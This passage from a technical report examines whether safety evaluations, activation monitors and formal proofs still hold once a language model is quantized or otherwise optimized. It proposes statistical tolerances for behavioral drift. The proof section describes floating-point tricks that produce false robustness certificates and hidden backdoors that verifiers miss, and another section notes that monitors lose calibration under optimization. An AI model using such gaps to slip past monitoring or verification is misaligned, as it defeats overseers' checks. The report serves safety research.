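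A divergence measured on the safety prompts themselves is more useful, especially near the start of the reply. If the first 20 tokens determine whether the model refuses, only their divergence matters. At 0.0001 nats per token, they total 0.002 nats, so an average failure rate of 1% over the tested prompts can rise to at most 1.8%. For an agent that writes 50,000 tokens in a session, the same per-token figure adds up to 5 nats, which puts almost no limit on the failure rate.

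### Claims and methods

The table below uses three ratings. "Carries over" means the existing evidence still supports the claim. "Needs a check" means a limited comparison with the reference configuration can settle whether the claim still holds. "Must be re-established" means the lab needs new evidence from the served configuration.

The column for strict methods assumes correct software and arithmetic without rounding error. In practice, an exact optimization such as strict speculative decoding also changes the rounding, so the rounding column applies to it too.

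| Claim | Strict method | Rounding-level change | Approximate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate on fixed prompts | Carries over | Carries over | Needs a check |
| Rare events | Carries over | Needs a check | Must be re-established |
| Capability ceiling | Carries over | Carries over | Needs a check |
| Obedience to system instructions | Carries over | Carries over | Must be re-established |
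| Monitor that reads activations | Needs a check | Needs a check | Must be re-established |
| Monitor that reads written reasoning | Carries over | Carries over | Must be re-established |
| Privacy and timing | Must be re-established | Needs a check | Must be re-established |
| Attacker's cost in attempts | Carries over | Needs a check | Must be re-established |
| Attacker's cost in money or time | Must be re-established | Needs a check | Must be re-established |
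| Formal proof over real numbers | Carries over | Must be re-established | Must be re-established |

Rounding differences should keep an average rate within the noise floor, because the changes that raise the rate and those that lower it mostly cancel out. Switching to another inference program is a bigger change, since its default settings may differ too. For an approximate method, the lab can run the original prompts through both the original and optimized configurations and compare the two replies to each prompt.

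A paired test is too small to rule out rare failures. If 1,000 prompts produce no new failures, the true rate of new failures could still be 0.3%, which is 3,000 times one in a million. Rounding is mainly a threat at temperature 0, where it can turn a consistent refusal into an occasional harmful reply.

System instructions get the strictest rating for approximate methods mainly because eviction can delete them. Relaxed verification is also a risk because a small draft model may follow instructions less reliably than its target. Quantization at 8 bits is less worrying, but the halved Minitron models lost more than half of their instruction-following score while keeping most of their knowledge.

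Some optimizations cause problems for a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. Ai and colleagues found that cache eviction can weaken the link between the reasoning and the answer. In speculative decoding with relaxed verification, the draft model may have chosen some of the words the monitor reads. Neither problem arises with a strict method.

### Why a weaker copy can exceed a capability ceiling

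If a model fails at a set of dangerous tasks, a slightly worse copy will usually fail at them too, but there are several exceptions.

An optimization can lower a model's average performance without lowering its performance on every task. When Kübler and colleagues gave a Llama model an 8-bit KV cache, its overall score fell, yet about 4% of all answers went from wrong to right. A claim that a model fails at all twenty network intrusions in a set depends on its result on each one. The claim carries over to the optimized model if the original never came close to succeeding, but it might not if the original nearly succeeded at one.

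Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. If the original declined some tasks and the lab counted those as failures, a copy that refuses less may succeed at them. *Jagged Robustness* describes a 4-bit copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that followed ordinary instructions less well than the original but deceived more often and fulfilled more unsafe requests, and its replies stayed coherent. A lab can avoid this underestimate by measuring the capability ceiling on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

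Unlearning is another exception, because rounding can restore the weights that held the removed knowledge. If the ceiling depends on unlearning, a lab should re-establish the claim for the optimized model.

### Monitors that read activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates, for example, whether a reply is deceptive. The lab calibrates the probe's threshold on a particular set of activations. Suppose harmless replies have a mean score of 0 and deceptive ones a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then catches 95% of deceptive replies and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. If an optimization lowers every score by 0.5, the probe separates the two groups just as well, but the old threshold catches only 88% of deceptive replies. The lab can restore the original rates by lowering the threshold to 1.83.

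Even strict methods can interfere with a monitor that reads activations. In speculative decoding, the target model also computes activations for drafted tokens that it then rejects, so a monitor that includes them would score text the user never sees. Prefix caching stores keys and values but normally not the activations between layers, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt would miss the cached part. A probe that reads only the last prompt token would be unaffected.

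Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect of rounding. The study trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then ran them at other batch sizes and in other 16- and 32-bit formats. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed, but this average combines two very different cases:

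- If the two runs had produced the same tokens at the positions that Khatri recorded, 0.15% of verdicts changed.
- If the text had diverged, 12.9% changed.

Rounding alone changed few of the probes' verdicts. Most changed verdicts came from a change in the text the probes were applied to. The verdicts were also more stable than the model's output. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 flipped 0.14% of verdicts at the prompt, compared with 2.1% of first tokens.

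Most of these changes didn't show up in accuracy figures because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 points on average. Khatri recommends comparing verdicts example by example. For probes applied to replies, the remedies are batch-invariant decoding or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before probing it.

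The probes classified film reviews and spam, which are easier tasks than detecting deception. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive because they tend to use strict thresholds on harder material, where more cases may lie close to the boundary. One configuration failed completely because a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model produced activations too large for the float16 format, and 80% of the stored data was invalid values. A monitor should detect such values and raise an error instead of returning a verdict.

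The results for quantized weights are mixed. *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports that probes for privacy violations stayed accurate on 4-bit, 8-bit and bfloat16 versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that the gap between harmful and harmless content in a model's activations shrank from 5.67 to 5.42 standard deviations at 4 bits, and that no other concept drifted more.

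*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. Duan kept the autoencoder fixed while quantizing a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity had a correlation above 0.9 with its original activity.

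| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original by this measure, although nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were blurred rather than lost. Duan used simple rounding with one scale per output channel, so a more careful 4-bit method would probably do less damage.

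These findings are compatible if the probes rely on strong signals. In Duan's test at 6 bits, 92% of the features with the highest peak activity survived, compared with 5% of those with the lowest. A monitor for a broad distinction such as harmful versus harmless may therefore need only a new threshold, while one for a faint feature may stop working. The lab can check whether a probe still works by running it unchanged on the optimized model. Training a new probe normally requires fresh labeled examples, as *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) notes for model upgrades.

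A working monitor doesn't show that the model still behaves safely. Li and Harris detected harmful requests in the activations of a layer-skipping model, but the model still complied with the requests. Kadadekar tried four standard probes on quantized models, and none could distinguish the builds whose refusal rates had collapsed from the others.

### Cheaper inference helps attackers too

Suppose a lab estimates that an attacker needs 10,000 attempts, at one cent each, to defeat the safeguards. An exact optimization leaves the expected number of attempts unchanged. But if it halves the price per attempt, the attack costs $50 instead of $100. If it also doubles the speed, an attack that took 28 hours takes 14.

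Optimizations can help attackers more or less than they help ordinary users. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, strict speculative decoding sped up replies to jailbreak prompts far less than replies to school mathematics problems. Prefix caching may help an attacker more, because the server can reuse most of the prefill if every attempt starts with the same long text and only the ending changes.

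Dollar estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That rate reflects better models as well as faster inference. If it holds, the $100 attack would cost under $8 a year later.

The same reasoning applies to capability tests with a fixed budget. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of independent attempts and the budget covers ten attempts, the probability of at least one success is 9.6%. If the same budget covers 130 attempts, the probability rises to 73%, although the model hasn't changed. A capability ceiling should therefore state the number of attempts and the computation allowed, and the lab should recalculate the risk when prices fall.

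A safety claim stated as the number of attempts an attack takes stays valid longer, particularly if the provider limits how many requests each user can send. But an approximate method can raise or lower that number. Rounding can matter too, because it can vary with the server's load, so an attacker who resends the same prompt at temperature 0 may get a different reply.

### Formal proofs and floating-point arithmetic

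Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks, most often that an image classifier is *robust*, meaning that its answer stays the same for every image within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a given one. A common method computes a constant $L$ that limits how fast the gap between the top two scores can shrink as the image changes. If the gap is larger than $L\varepsilon$, the image gets a certificate. For example, if the gap is 3, $L$ is 8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 2.4, so the top answer can't change.

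The proof assumes real-number arithmetic, and rounding can invalidate it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes attacks that use rounding errors to make particular verifiers, such as CROWN, give wrong results. The attack method also applies to other verifiers that don't properly account for rounding. Slack in the certificate, such as the 0.6 in the example, may not absorb these errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on three image classifiers and found false certificates for all of them.

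For normally trained networks, these false certificates had no practical importance, because no test image had one at the standard distances of 0.14 to 0.3. With 32-bit numbers, they appeared only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At 16 bits, they appeared at 0.0004 to 0.009, much closer to the standard range.

Someone who controls a network's weights can make its rounding errors large enough to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then subtracted the effect in the next layer. In real-number arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so the large values cause large rounding errors. The network kept 98.33% accuracy and still received certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates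 were false. In a similar network for small color photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves more generally that a correct statement about the real-number network need not hold for the deployed one. For example, the sum $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where rounding removes the 1. An attacker can use such differences to build a hidden switch into a network, so that it behaves well in the verifier's arithmetic and badly on the server. All the verifiers tested in the paper missed backdoors of this kind.

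Murray calculates how far rounding can move the scores and requires the gap to exceed $L\varepsilon$ by at least that much. Most of the tested networks lose few certificates as a result. Another option is to verify a network that uses integer or fixed-point arithmetic, where a proof can account for rounding more easily. Quantization could therefore make a proof easier, provided the proof is about the quantized network.

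### Transferring a proof to an approximated network

A proof about the original weights does not directly cover quantized or pruned ones, but a verifier can reuse part of the work. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) divides the network at a middle layer, finds a region of activations from which the remaining layers always give the right answer, and adapts that region to the approximated network. If all the permitted inputs lead into the adapted region, the verifier can stop at that layer. For quantized networks, this was typically 1.55 times as fast as verifying from scratch, and at best 4.1 times. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) instead reuses the way the original proof divided the problem into cases.

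A statistical method transfers more simply. In *randomized smoothing*, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has a probability of at least $p>1/2$ under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, estimate an upper limit $\zeta$ on how often the original and approximated networks disagree on the noisy copies, and replace $p$ with $p-\zeta$. With $\sigma=1$, $p=0.90$ and $\zeta=0.01$, the guaranteed distance falls from 1.28 to 1.23. For 8-bit networks, the average limit was below 0.01.

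Optimizing a language model can't raise its failure rate by more than the share of replies whose label changes. If at most 1% of labels change, a 2% failure rate can rise to at most 3%. Like total variation distance, this bound is useful for average rates but too loose to support a claim that failures are one in a million.

The proofs are still far from covering language models. Murray's theory applies to networks with simple activation functions that cause no rounding of their own, which excludes the softmax in attention. Murray mentions recent work that applies real-number certificates to networks with billions of parameters, so size may not be the main obstacle. But *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) tests proof reuse only on handwritten digits and small photographs, with ten possible answers each. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens,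 hundreds of times in a row, and each choice changes the next input. There is also no mathematical definition of a harmful reply for a theorem to rule out.

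## Setting a tolerance for behavioral drift

Approximate methods nearly always change some replies, so a lab that adopts one has to decide how much change it will accept without repeating its full safety evaluation. A figure such as "three points" is only one part of this tolerance. For a chat assistant, the whole tolerance might look like this:

- Claim: the model complies with fewer than 2% of a defined set of harmful requests.
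- Measure: the prompts, the sampling settings and the classifier that labels the replies.
- Noise floor: the churn on these prompts when only the batch size changes.
- Margin: the largest acceptable rise in the compliance rate.
- Test: the statistical method, the confidence level and the number of prompts.
- Consequence of failure: the lab keeps serving the reference configuration until it has repeated the full evaluation.

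The lab should settle all of this before it sees any results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) set its margin of 3 percentage points, about 16 of 542 programming tasks, after the data were in. After correction for multiple comparisons, a 4-bit format missed the usual 0.05 cutoff at two model sizes, with a p-value of 0.051 at each. With a slightly wider margin, both would have passed.

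Most published comparisons don't state a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None gave a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a result the developers had measured.

### Deriving the margin from headroom

The margin should depend on how close the reference configuration already is to the limit. Suppose it complied with 20 of 2,000 harmful prompts, or 1%. The true rate could be higher, and the 95% confidence interval extends to 1.54%. The *headroom* is the distance from there to the limit:

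$$2.00\%-1.54\%=0.46\text{ points}$$

Researchers often use much larger round numbers. Kadadekar used 3 points for speculative decoding, and Kaya used 5 points for quantization. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzles, uses 10 points to match the tolerance of the benchmark's difficulty levels. These margins may suit their purposes, but in the example, a 3-point margin would let the failure rate quadruple from 1% to 4%.

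A lab can gain headroom by testing the reference on more prompts. If it found 200 failures in 20,000 prompts, the rate would still be 1%, but the upper limit would fall to 1.15% and the headroom would grow to 0.85 points.

Labeling errors can use up the headroom. In Kaya's forced-start test, the automatic judge found harmful content in 21.1% of one model's replies, while human labelers found it in 38.3%. If a judge missed the same share of harmful replies in the example, the upper limit would be about 2.8% instead of 1.54%, which would leave no headroom. Much of Kaya's gap came from truncated replies, so other judges may do better. The lab can measure its own judge's error rate by labeling a sample of replies by hand before it sets the margin.

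### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose a lab compares two configurations on 100 prompts and four labels change, all from refusal to compliance. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go that way one time in 16. The p-value is therefore 0.06, so the difference is not significant by the usual standard, although the compliance rate has risen by four percentage points.

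Small tests can miss behavioral drift. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, calculate that with a churn of 10%, a test with 100 prompts reliably detects only shifts of at least 8.9 points. With 500 prompts, the minimum is 4.0 points.

Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between original and compressed models and applied a margin of 2 points. Among builds that hobbyists and other third parties made from 2023-era models, 4.9% were demonstrably equivalent to the original and 26.5% were significantly different. For 69%, the data were too sparse to show either. Among newer builds from a single vendor, 17.2% were equivalent and 6.1% were different, but 78% of comparisons were still inconclusive.

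An equivalence test avoids this problem. Let $b$ be the number of prompts where only the served configuration fails, $g$ the number where only the reference fails, and $n$ the total. The estimated shift and its 90% confidence interval are

$$\hat d=\frac{b-g}{n},\qquad \hat d\;\pm\;1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+g-(b-g)^2/n}}{n}.$$

An equivalence test requires both ends of the interval to lie within the margin $m$, while a *non-inferiority* test only requires the upper end to be below $m$. A non-inferiority test suits the example because a drop in harmful compliance can't invalidate the claim. The lab can set a separate margin for refusals of harmless requests, which may rise at the same time.

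Suppose the lab tries 3,000 prompts. On 18 of them only the served configuration complies, and on 14 only the reference does. The shift is 0.13 percentage points and the upper end of the interval is 0.44, just within the margin of 0.46. With a split of 19 to 13, the upper end would be 0.51 and the change would fail. Neither shift would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

### How many prompts a test needs

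The *power* of a test is its probability of passing a change that deserves to pass. If the true shift is zero and the churn is $c$, a power of 80% requires about

$$n=\frac{8.56\,c}{m^2}\;\text{ (equivalence)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad n=\frac{6.18\,c}{m^2}\;\text{ (non-inferiority)}.$$

Equivalence takes more prompts because chance can push the interval past the margin at either end.

| Churn | Margin, points | Prompts for equivalence | Prompts for non-inferiority |
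|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 950 | 690 |
| 10% | 1 | 8,600 | 6,200 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 40,500 | 29,200 |
| 1% | 1 | 860 | 620 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 4,000 | 2,900 |

Singh publishes similar tables for common benchmarks but uses the factor 6.18 for equivalence, which gives a power of only about 60%. Reaching 80% requires nearly 40% more questions than the tables list. The tables are still useful for comparing benchmarks. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, needs about three times as many questions as GPQA, a much harder science test, because typical churn is 14% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA. A lab therefore has to measure churn in a pilot rather than guess the sample size from how difficult the prompts are.

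If the true shift isn't zero, the number of prompts needed grows quickly. With a true rise of 0.2 points, only 0.26 points of the 0.46-point margin remain, so the non-inferiority test needs about 9,100 prompts instead of 2,900. Random sampling also adds churn. When Kaya ran the same 16-bit models twice at temperature 0.7, 15% to 19% of the labels differed. At 15% churn, the 0.46-point test would need about 44,000 prompts with one reply each. Averaging several replies per prompt reduces this noise.

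Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping prompts whose labels are unlikely to change, because running them takes compute but adds no information about the difference. They cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the label changes. The lab then has to widen the margin. If half the prompts contain all the changes, the shift on that half is twice the shift on the full set, so a margin of 0.46 points becomes 0.92. Dropping prompts is risky for a new kind of optimization, because prompts that are stable under quantization may not be stable when the model skips layers.

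If the served configuration produces no new failures in $n$ prompts, the rate of new failures is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. About 650 prompts with no new failures are therefore enough for the 0.46-point margin, as are about 1,030 with exactly one. This works well for a method that changes very few labels, but at a churn of 1%, split evenly between the two directions, the chance of seeing no new failures in 650 prompts is only about 4%. To claim that failures are rarer than one in a million, the lab would need three million prompts without a failure.

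Testing the served configuration directly sometimes takes fewer prompts than comparing it with the reference. In the example, the lab could repeat its original test of 2,000 prompts. If the true failure rate is still 1%, there is a 95% chance of 27 failures or fewer, which puts the upper limit below 2%. The paired test needs 2,900 prompts because it allows for uncertainty in both the reference rate and the shift.

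A paired test makes more sense when the original evaluation took a lot of work, for example because experts spent weeks attacking the model. The lab can then compare the two configurations on a set of prompts that takes less work to run. But the headroom comes from the original evaluation, so the lab also needs evidence that a shift in that evaluation's results would show up at least as strongly on the substitute prompts.

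### Measures that can clear a change

Some measures are good enough to approve a change, while others can only show that it needs a closer look:

| Measure | Can it clear a change? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level divergence | Rarely | An average can hide large changes on a few prompts |
| Churn | Yes, if its upper limit is below the margin | High churn is often harmless |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Yes, for claims about refusals | Refusal doesn't measure how harmful the other replies are |
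| Attack success | Yes, for the attacks tested | Attackers can design new attacks for the optimization |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Yes, for claims about over-refusal | It doesn't cover harmful replies |
| Refusal-template index | No | Its developer tuned it on the builds used to test it |
| General quality score | No | It can rise while refusals fall |

Low churn can be enough to accept a change, because the overall shift can't be larger than the churn, but high churn is weak evidence of a large shift. In Singh's collection, the median churn was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

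The *refusal-template index* is the quick screen that Kadadekar proposed for quantized models. It uses four features of a model's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the share of distinct openings
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- their average length

For each feature, the index rescales the size of the change from the original model so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. It then adds up the rescaled changes, giving more weight to features that correlated strongly with the loss of refusals. Kadadekar treats a score below 0.10 as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high risk.

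The index flagged all ten dangerous builds in the study, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. The rescaling also makes each score depend on the other builds in the study. If someone added a build with much larger changes, the scores of all the others would fall, and a dangerous build might drop below 0.10. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index for other software and doesn't regard a low score as proof of safety. A lab could use the index to reject bad builds before spending money on the full comparison.

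Whatever measure it uses, the lab has to keep the scoring and the prompt wording fixed. In one of Singh's tests, a different rule for extracting answers from the same text raised a model's mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%. Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points across three wordings of the same questions, while 4-bit quantization never changed it by more than 3.2 points. They used only 50 questions per wording, so one answer was worth 2 points. Still, a lab that tested the two configurations with different wordings could mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the optimization.

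Whether a model passes an equivalence test can also depend on the source of the labels. The automatic judge's labels showed Kaya's 4-bit Llama to be equivalent to the original within 5 points in the forced-start test, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. The human labels covered fewer replies and gave an interval from −9.1 to +10.7, which is too wide to establish equivalence.

### Failures, retests and several claims at once

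If the whole confidence interval lies above the margin, the optimization has made the model less safe than the claim allows. If the interval includes the margin, the test is inconclusive, and the lab can reasonably collect more data. It should plan any extra data collection in advance, because retesting until a build passes makes a false pass more likely. A build whose true shift is exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing one test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

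The same problem arises if a lab makes several quantized builds and ships the first to pass. Builds made with the same method can differ. Singh quantized models with GPTQ and AWQ using five random samples of calibration text, and found that changing the sample could reverse which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons. The lab therefore has to retest any version it rebuilds.

Most labs will have several claims to protect, and a change should pass only if it passes for all of them. This requirement makes harmless changes fail more often, without making it easier for harmful ones to pass. If ten independent non-inferiority tests each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 2.2 times as many prompts per test. Combining all the prompts into one average would need fewer prompts, but small gains elsewhere could then offset a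 large loss in one area, such as self-harm.

A lab can also check the test with two controls. The reference model run at a different batch size should pass, and a model whose failure rate is known to exceed the reference model's by more than the margin should fail. If the first control often fails, the test has too few prompts for its margin.

### Stacked and successive changes

Operators usually combine optimizations, for example 4-bit weights with cache eviction. Let $P_0$ be the reference distribution, $P_1$ the distribution after quantization, and $P_2$ the distribution after adding eviction to the quantized model. Then

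$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_2)\le \mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2).$$

When a lab uses both quantization and eviction, the total churn is at most the sum of the churn from each step, and the total shift is exactly the sum of the two shifts. The lab could therefore divide its margin into a *drift budget*, with 0.30 points for quantization and 0.16 for eviction. The total KL divergence, however, can be larger than the sum of the steps.

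The budget works only if the lab measures each step on top of the previous one. Testing each step separately on the original model can miss their combined effect. Suppose refusal leads compliance by 0.5 in logits, and quantization and cache eviction each reduce that lead by 0.3. With greedy decoding, the model still refuses under either method alone, so both tests show no change. If the reductions add when both methods are used, the lead falls by 0.6 and the model complies.

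Singh et al.'s *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, which studies accuracy and speed, similarly concludes that no layer of the serving system can be evaluated in isolation. For example, a compiler that merges operations can increase or reduce the error from quantization.

Dividing the margin between optimizations also requires more prompts. With a margin of 0.23 points and a churn of 1% for each of two steps, the two non-inferiority tests need about 11,700 prompts each. A single test of both optimizations against the reference needs at most 5,800, even if their churn adds up to 2%. The lab should therefore test the complete stack and use separate tests mainly to find which component caused a failure.

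The same arithmetic applies to successive releases. If a lab compares each new configuration only with the one before, ten releases could each raise the failure rate by 0.4 points and still pass a test with a 0.46-point margin. Together they would raise the rate from 1% to 5%. Comparing every release with the original reference prevents this.

### Precedents in benchmarking, medicine and AI law

MLPerf is a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software from the industry consortium MLCommons. It sets accuracy targets so that participants can't gain speed by badly degrading the model. In the division with the strictest rules, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 must reach at least 99% of its 16-bit reference score. Older rounds listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* required 99% of the 32-bit accuracy for image classification.

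A relative rule like this would be a poor tolerance for refusals, because it allows a larger proportional increase in failures when the reference is safer. If the reference refuses 99% of harmful requests, 99% of that is 98.01%, so the failure rate could nearly double, from 1% to 1.99%. If the reference refuses 99.9%, the failure rate could rise elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, MLCommons (2026) sets fixed targets in mathematics, science and programming, such as 82.92% on AIME competition problems, with eight attempts at each. None of the targets measures safety, but two additional checks would be useful in a safety test:

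- Participants measure speed on easy summarization tasks and accuracy on hard problems, so they could use a faster but less accurate setup for the speed test. A compliance test therefore checks accuracy in the mode used to measure speed. A lab should likewise run its safety tests on the configuration that answers users.
- The average reply in the speed test must be within 10% of the reference length. This could catch the longer replies that relaxed speculative decoding sometimes produces.

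Medical regulation has a closer parallel to a tolerance set in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application, while other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

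An AI lab could write a similar plan that lists the permitted formats, cache settings and acceptance rules, with the test for each. But the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the changes happen. A lab that writes its own plan also judges whether the margins are strict enough, and it saves money if they are loose.

Rules for general-purpose AI are vaguer. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish a new report when they deploy a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, but the law sets no numerical threshold. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to update their safety reports after material changes in a model's capabilities or tendencies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework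 calls for new evaluations if a significant change in how the company deploys a model means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

None of these three documents sets a numerical limit on behavioral drift. The developer's criteria largely determine whether a 4-bit copy that complies with 4% of harmful requests instead of 1% counts as a substantial modification. A published limit would make those criteria easier to check.

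### Strict or loose margins

The best argument for strict margins is scale. If a service receives a million harmful requests a month, a rise of 0.46 percentage points in the rate of harmful replies means 4,600 more of them each month. Attackers can raise that number by concentrating on prompts where the optimized model fails. The company also gets the savings from faster inference, while other people may suffer the harm.

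On the other hand, halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, and a strict margin without enough prompts blocks every change. With 950 prompts and a churn of 10%, the confidence interval extends 1.7 points in each direction, so even a harmless change can't pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin. A lab in that position may be tempted to stop testing or to look for a measure that is easier to pass. It might also keep an old configuration with known flaws because it can't get the replacement approved.

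A looser margin on the model can be reasonable if other safeguards protect users. Suppose a separate filter blocks 90% of harmful replies. If it also blocks 90% of those the optimization adds, a 2-point rise in the model's failure rate raises the rate of harmful replies reaching users by only 0.2 points. But the filter may be worse at recognizing the added replies, so the lab should measure the failure rate with the filter in place.

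The choice should therefore depend on the claim. A margin of a few points may be fine for refusals of harmless requests, where mistakes are annoying but users can rephrase. For common but moderate harms, the headroom calculation gives a defensible number. For catastrophic harms whose rate must stay below one in a million, no practical number of ordinary prompts can verify the margin, so a lab that relies on such a claim has good reason to stay with exact optimizations.

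## Detecting drift in the deployed system

A tolerance protects users only if their requests run on the configuration that passed the tests. The deployed configuration can differ from the tested one even when no one has chosen a new optimization, because a large service runs on several kinds of hardware, gets frequent software updates and spreads requests over many groups of servers.

### How the served configuration drifts

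Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips. In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped (InfoQ, 2025). A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Misconfigured Google-chip servers corrupted some output for up to nine days, and a compiler bug affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, so user reports didn't point to any single cause.

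Even a dated model name can refer to more than one configuration. OpenAI's older interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each reply, a code for the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. A GPT-4o version dated May 2024 returned the fewest different codes, 37, while GPT-4.1 returned 223. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, so a new code doesn't prove that the model behaved differently.

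Other companies host open-weight models on their own servers and may compress the weights. Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it found widespread differences between outside hosts of its Kimi models and its own service. Many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported came from wrong sampling settings rather than compression.

### Anthropic's April 2026 incident

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* is the fullest public account of an efficiency change that went wrong. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has access to its reasons for each edit.

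On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make sessions resume faster after more than an hour idle. By then the cached prompt would have expired, and the server would have to process the whole conversation again, so the program was meant to delete old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Instead, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn, so each request kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model also lost its reasoning from the current turn.

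The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept changing the beginning of the prompt, so requests missed the cache. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users hit their usage limits sooner.

Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One affected only internal servers, and the other, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

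Two other changes made the problem harder to diagnose. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 and reversed the change on April 7. On April 16, it instructed the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no loss from that instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the reports looked like ordinary variation at first, and internal evaluations didn't reproduce the reported problems.

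The deletion bug depended on a session's history, not on the wording of a prompt. An automated test that starts a fresh session and finishes in ten minutes will never trigger such a bug, however many prompts it contains. A tester has to simulate the idle hour and then continue the session for several turns.

This was a fault in the product layer, and Anthropic says its inference layer was unaffected. The product removed text from requests before they reached the servers, which correctly processed what they received. An audit of the inference software alone would therefore have found nothing wrong.

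Anthropic now has more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code, and it runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. Changes that could reduce the model's intelligence will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When it tested this on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

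### Replaying fixed prompts

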